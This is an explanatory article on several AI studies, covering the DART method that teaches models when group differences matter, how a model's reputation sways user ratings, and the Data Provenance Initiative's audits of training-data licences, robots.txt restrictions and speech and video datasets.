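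The pattern is less predictable when the user's traits are stated. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the advice on quitting smoking that six commercial models gave to different kinds of user. Five of the six gave fewer facts to experts than to novices. This suggests that less knowledgeable users don't always get less information, though smoking advice is a narrow test.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues were particularly concerned about memory features, which let a chatbot carry personal details from one conversation to the next. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) offers some support for this concern. It used small language models to simulate users learning facts from larger models. The simulated users' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model had a personal history to draw on. It is unknown whether human learners' accuracy would fall as much.

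### Teaching a model when group differences matter

According to the ACL Anthology, Kabbara, Emami and Robert Morabito proposed a check in 2023 on methods for making models less toxic. If researchers reverse the definition of toxicity, the method's effect should reverse too. Treating everyone identically isn't always right, since customs can differ within a country. Indica, a 2026 test that Kabbara and Emami built with other colleagues, covers everyday customs in five regions of India. People from all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of its questions, and the eight models tested tended to treat Central and North India as the default.

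In *DART* (2026), Pan, Liang, Kabbara and Emami tried to train models to recognise when a difference between groups is relevant. One example asks whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education. The correct label is "yes", because religion is relevant to the job. If a manager asks whether to consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer, the label is "no". The model must give the label and a short explanation.

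DART stands for Distill–Audit–Repair Training. In the first stage, a stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat, receives each question with its correct label and writes an explanation. The smaller model (an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in the main experiment) then learns to reproduce these explanations and labels. In the diocese example, the original Llama wrongly answered that hiring should ignore identity. After the first stage, it correctly answered "yes" but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The researchers use the term "harm drift" for this pattern, in which the decision improves but the explanation gets worse.

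The audit compares the two models' explanations, $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$, for the same question. A toxicity classifier $H$ gives each a score from 0 to 1, and flags the pair if

$$H(r_{\text{after}}) - H(r_{\text{before}}) > 0.01$$

DeepSeek-Chat then checks whether the new explanation is more harmful. It confirmed 435 cases among 1,624 questions. Most were less blatant than the diocese example. Typically, the trained model had stopped pointing out a harmful assumption that the original model had identified. In the repair stage, DeepSeek-Chat writes safer explanations for the same correct labels, and the smaller model trains on these along with the original material.

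Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%, and harm drift cases fell by 72.6%, from 435 to 119. The gain in accuracy came from questions that called for equal treatment, where it rose from 11.3% to 72.6%, because the original model had said "yes" far too often. On questions where group differences matter, like the diocese example, accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 65.2%. The original model had also given no readable label for 26.8% of questions, and the researchers counted these as errors.

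The evidence for the fall in harm drift is weaker. Pan and colleagues describe running the audit on the test questions and then using the flagged cases for repair, so the final model had trained on the same questions used to calculate the 72.6% figure. This matters much less for accuracy, which had already reached 68.2% before the repair. The team also tested the finished model on 280 separate open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, where appropriate responses rose from 39.8% to 77.5% and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

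DeepSeek-Chat also served as teacher and judge and wrote the repairs, which could favour explanations written in its own style. On 200 examples, its agreement with human reviewers was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using GPT-4 as the judge instead gave nearly identical accuracy and toxicity. The results are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but both models could make the same errors.

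### Rating a model by its reputation

People's judgements also have problems. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked how much a user's opinion of a model depends on what someone has told them about it. Kabbara is sixth of the seven authors, and Emami is again last.

The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States and assigned each person one of six models, three GPT models and three Claude models. Participants first saw a page describing their model's release year and abilities. The description was accurate for a third of them, oversold the model for another third (for example, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it for the rest. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

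Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual capability. The description had no statistically significant effect on quality, but it did affect how people worked. On the acronyms, people in the undersold group sent fewer, longer messages and treated the model more like a partner, while those in the oversold group submitted wording closer to the model's own.

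Participants' ratings rose or fell depending on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human raters' scores (0.30, about the same as the raters' correlation with one another). Scores this noisy could easily hide a modest link between quality and ratings. They could also hide a small effect of the description on the work itself.

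Morabito and colleagues had each person rate a single named model, so their finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside products, where people know what they are using, than to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. If reputation influences those votes, a well-marketed model could still rank higher than its answers deserve. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, which should remove much of the problem unless users recognise a model by its style. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations alongside their ratings.

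## Tracing the sources and licences of AI training data

Fulay, Kabbara and colleagues chose the training data for their reward models, so they could search it for political content when investigating why the models leaned left. Developers often know much less about their data, and may fine-tune a model on hundreds of datasets without knowing who wrote the text or whether its creators allow commercial use. Since 2023, Kabbara has worked on this problem with the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and legal experts. Data provenance is the record of where a dataset came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it.

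Shayne Longpre and Robert Mahari led the group's first audit. Both were graduate students at MIT when a journal published it in August 2024, according to MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, and Mahari was also studying law at Harvard. Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, advised on the project's design, writing and experiments. She is now chief executive of Adaption Labs, according to the AI Engineer conference page *Sara Hooker*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that she founded the company with Sudip Roy.

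### From a hosting site to the original source

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers commonly use for fine-tuning. According to the paper's contribution list, Kabbara, the ninth listed author, was a core contributor and adviser who led the work of identifying where each dataset's text came from.

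One example in the paper is SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016. Its creators took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. One worker read a paragraph explaining that precipitation falls under gravity and asked what causes it to fall. Wikipedia's contributors wrote the paragraphs, while the dataset's creators may hold rights in the questions. If someone later adds SQuAD to a larger collection, a developer may see only the collection's name and licence.

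To recover the original terms, an annotator works backwards:

1. Gather every licence that the hosting sites, the paper and the collection give for the dataset.
2. Look for one that the creators attached to the data itself. A licence for the accompanying code doesn't count.
3. Record the type of licence, or "unspecified" if the search finds none.
4. Note whether it allows commercial use, requires credit to the source, or requires people who adapt the data to share it on the same terms. If a dataset has several licences, the strictest condition applies.
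5. Add details that a company's lawyers might want, such as who made the dataset, where the text came from and how many people have downloaded it.

To trace the text sources, PhD students and postdocs read the roughly 500 papers behind the datasets and used GPT-4 to find mentions of sources they had missed. About 22% of the datasets drew on online encyclopedias, mostly Wikipedia, and 16% on social media. For 7%, the source was web pages that the dataset creators had not identified.

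Dataset licences can be misreported, conflict or be overlooked. People who upload a dataset often copy the licence from its GitHub page when that licence covers only the code. People who combine datasets may replace the original terms with stricter or looser ones. Sometimes the original licences conflict because each requires the whole collection to be released under that same licence. Developers can also overlook the terms attached to the sources of their data. The makers of WizardCoder, a programming model, released it for commercial use although they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using that output to build competitors.

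### What the headline percentages count

The audit is best known for finding that more than 70% of the datasets lacked licence information on the sites where developers find them. The figure was 72% on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code, a catalogue that linked papers to their code and data. After its own search, the team still found no licence for 31% of the datasets. Some of their creators may never have chosen one.

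The other headline figure is harder to interpret. The abstract gives "error rates of 50%+", and MIT News wrote that about half the datasets had information containing errors, but the paper does not define an error rate. The closest results compare the category each site gave a dataset (commercial, non-commercial, academic-only or unspecified) with the category the team assigned. In this table, every percentage is a share of all 1,858 datasets, and the last three rows follow from the paper's counts:

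| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site listed no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site's category differed from the team's | 57% | 65% | 46% |
| It differed because the site listed no licence and the team found one | 47% | 48% | 42% |
| Site said commercial, team found non-commercial or academic-only | 3% | 7% | under 1% |

Most of the errors are therefore the same omissions counted again. The last row matters most to a company that wants to avoid training a product on data whose terms forbid it. The figures there are small but still large enough to matter. Of the 432 datasets the team found with non-commercial or academic-only terms, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use.

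The percentages also depend on what counts as a dataset. Five collections supplied 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, and one of these, a set of code changes called CommitPackFT, counts as 277. The way one large collection labels its datasets could therefore change the totals a good deal.

The team published its records in the Data Provenance Explorer, a website where developers can filter datasets by licence, source or language. The site also generates a "data provenance card", which works like a bibliography for training data. Developers who combine datasets can join their cards, which is much easier than merging long written descriptions. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit EleutherAI, told MIT News that many policy proposals assume people can correctly identify data licences, and that the audit showed they can't. She had already advised the group on its next study, though MIT News presented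 her as an outsider to the audit.

### What a licence can settle

A developer can't tell from a correct licence label alone whether training is lawful. A licence matters only if the person who granted it had rights in the data and the law requires permission for that use. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission, and other countries have different exceptions. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues collected licences as the creators reported them, assumed that the creators held some copyright, and warned that the results were not legal advice.

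Kabbara and his co-authors argue that licences have more force for fine-tuning data than for ordinary web text. Fair use partly depends on whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. Unlike a novelist, someone who writes questions and answers for a training set does so to train models, so a developer who trains on them would find it harder to claim a different purpose. The researchers also see licences as a way for creators to say how their work should be used, whether or not a court would enforce the terms.

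The audit treats OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence on text generated by its models, although the terms are a contract and may not bind a developer who downloads text that someone else generated. Non-commercial or academic-only terms applied to 61% of datasets released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years, and 45% of all datasets with such terms contained model-written text. Much of the apparent rise in restrictions may therefore come from the popularity of OpenAI's models as a source. The Explorer lets developers decide for themselves whether to exclude this data.

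Courts have since begun to rule on AI training. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta but warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal. Both cases concerned books, so neither judge ruled on the argument about datasets made for training.

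### Four partial remedies

Longpre, Mahari, Kabbara and five others set out a broader case in a 2024 position paper. Kabbara is the last author. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need good records before training, because nobody can yet reliably remove data from a finished model. They cite LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset that came down from Hugging Face after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. The paper compares four kinds of remedy:

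| Remedy | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks attached to content | C2PA (signed records of a file's origin), watermarks | People can check where a file came from | Little information on copyright or privacy, and a poor fit for large compilations |
| Ways to opt in or out | Website crawler settings, "do not train" registries | Creators or website owners can state their wishes | Developers can ignore them |
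| Documentation standards | Datasheets, Data Nutrition Labels | Detailed descriptions of a dataset | Uneven use and accuracy |
| Searchable libraries | Common Crawl, Hugging Face, the initiative's own | Developers can find and filter data | Each lacks coverage, detail or accuracy |

The paper calls for a common standard that would combine these remedies, so that information about consent and copyright stays with data when people repackage it. One obstacle is that companies become easier to sue when they disclose their training data. The paper suggests that lawmakers consider legal protection for companies that disclose, set minimum standards for major developers and fund the libraries. It also warns that a burdensome standard could hurt small developers and help large ones.

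The proposal is more persuasive about the problem than about who would do the work. Experts trace each dataset in the group's own library by hand, which makes the library accurate but keeps it small. A universal standard would need dataset creators to supply most of the information, but the 2023 audit found that they or the hosting sites often failed to provide even a licence.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

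Before fine-tuning, a language model learns from a much larger body of text, most of it from the web. Programs called crawlers collect this text by visiting pages automatically. A website can list the pages each crawler should avoid in a file named robots.txt. The format dates from the 1990s, has no legal force of its own, and can't express a condition such as "for research only".

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked how the instructions in websites' robots.txt files and terms of service changed from January 2016 to April 2024, using monthly copies from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. It covered about 14,000 web domains behind three public text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The contribution list names Kabbara as one of three leads for reviewing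 the annotations, one of five leads for writing, and a senior adviser.

They measured text in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. A token counted as restricted if its website barred at least one of seven organisations from crawling the whole site. About 1% of the text in the three collections was restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year. It rose most for news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%.

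These figures show how much text a crawler would have to skip if it obeyed the new instructions, not how much disappeared from existing collections. Among C4's largest sources, websites barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%, so the headline measure overstates what most individual developers would lose.

Terms of service were stricter, and sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use supplied roughly 45 to 55% of the text, with margins of error of 15 to 30 percentage points. Few crawlers read such terms. Some sites (4.5%) mistakenly barred two crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, but did not bar ClaudeBot, the name it used.

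The most serious objection to using robots.txt to measure consent is that whoever controls the file may not have written anything on the site. A forum's owner can bar AI crawlers against its users' wishes, or admit them without asking. Longpre and colleagues concede that website administrators are "often imperfect proxies for the actual copyright holders", but defend the measure as the practical standard the web already uses. They take no position on whether a site with no restrictions has consented. They propose a new system in which owners would permit or forbid particular uses, such as search or non-commercial AI, without naming every crawler. This would make owners' wishes clearer, but it would still not record each author's.

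The study also compared web text with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of exchanges with ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sources, but fewer than 1% of the conversations concerned news. This difference could matter for fair use, since courts ask whether a new use harms the market for the original. The authors caution that WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a technical website and may not be typical, and that a chatbot can draw on news reports to answer questions that aren't about current events.

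The researchers projected that a further 2 to 4% of all the text would become restricted by April 2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. Such defaults make robots.txt and similar controls an even weaker guide to consent, because a site owner who never considered AI crawling can now appear to have refused it.

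### Speech and video

In the next audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. They recorded both each dataset's licence and the terms of the websites or models that had supplied its content. Kabbara is the last of its 43 authors, which suggests a senior role but doesn't show which parts of the work he did.

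| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with non-commercial or academic-only licences | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with a restricted source | 88% | 23% | 70% |
| Tokens or hours in datasets with a restricted source | 99.8% | 79% | 99% |

A developer who checked only the licences would miss most of the restrictions. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts datasets or their content, especially for speech, where fewer than a quarter of the datasets have a restricted source but those datasets contain most of the recordings. The method also gives each dataset the strictest terms among its sources, so a single restricted source makes the whole dataset count as restricted. The 99.8% figure therefore does not mean that someone has forbidden the use of nearly every sentence.

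For text, the restrictions often come from OpenAI and other companies whose models generated some of the data. For speech and video, they come largely from YouTube, the source of about 70% of the content in each. YouTube's terms prohibit outside crawlers even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence, so the terms can conflict with the creator's wishes. Longpre and colleagues do not say which should prevail. They treat enforceability as an open legal question and leave developers to apply their own standards.

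The audit also used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated dataset creators are by country. The scale runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration. The coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant improvement since 2013. Organisations in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of the content in each medium. Mahari had told MIT News that a Turkish dataset made mainly by people in the United States and China might leave out what matters culturally in Turkey. The number of languages in the data has grown to more than 600, but most new datasets still cover only one. Text became more evenly spread across language families, largely because of a few big multilingual projects.
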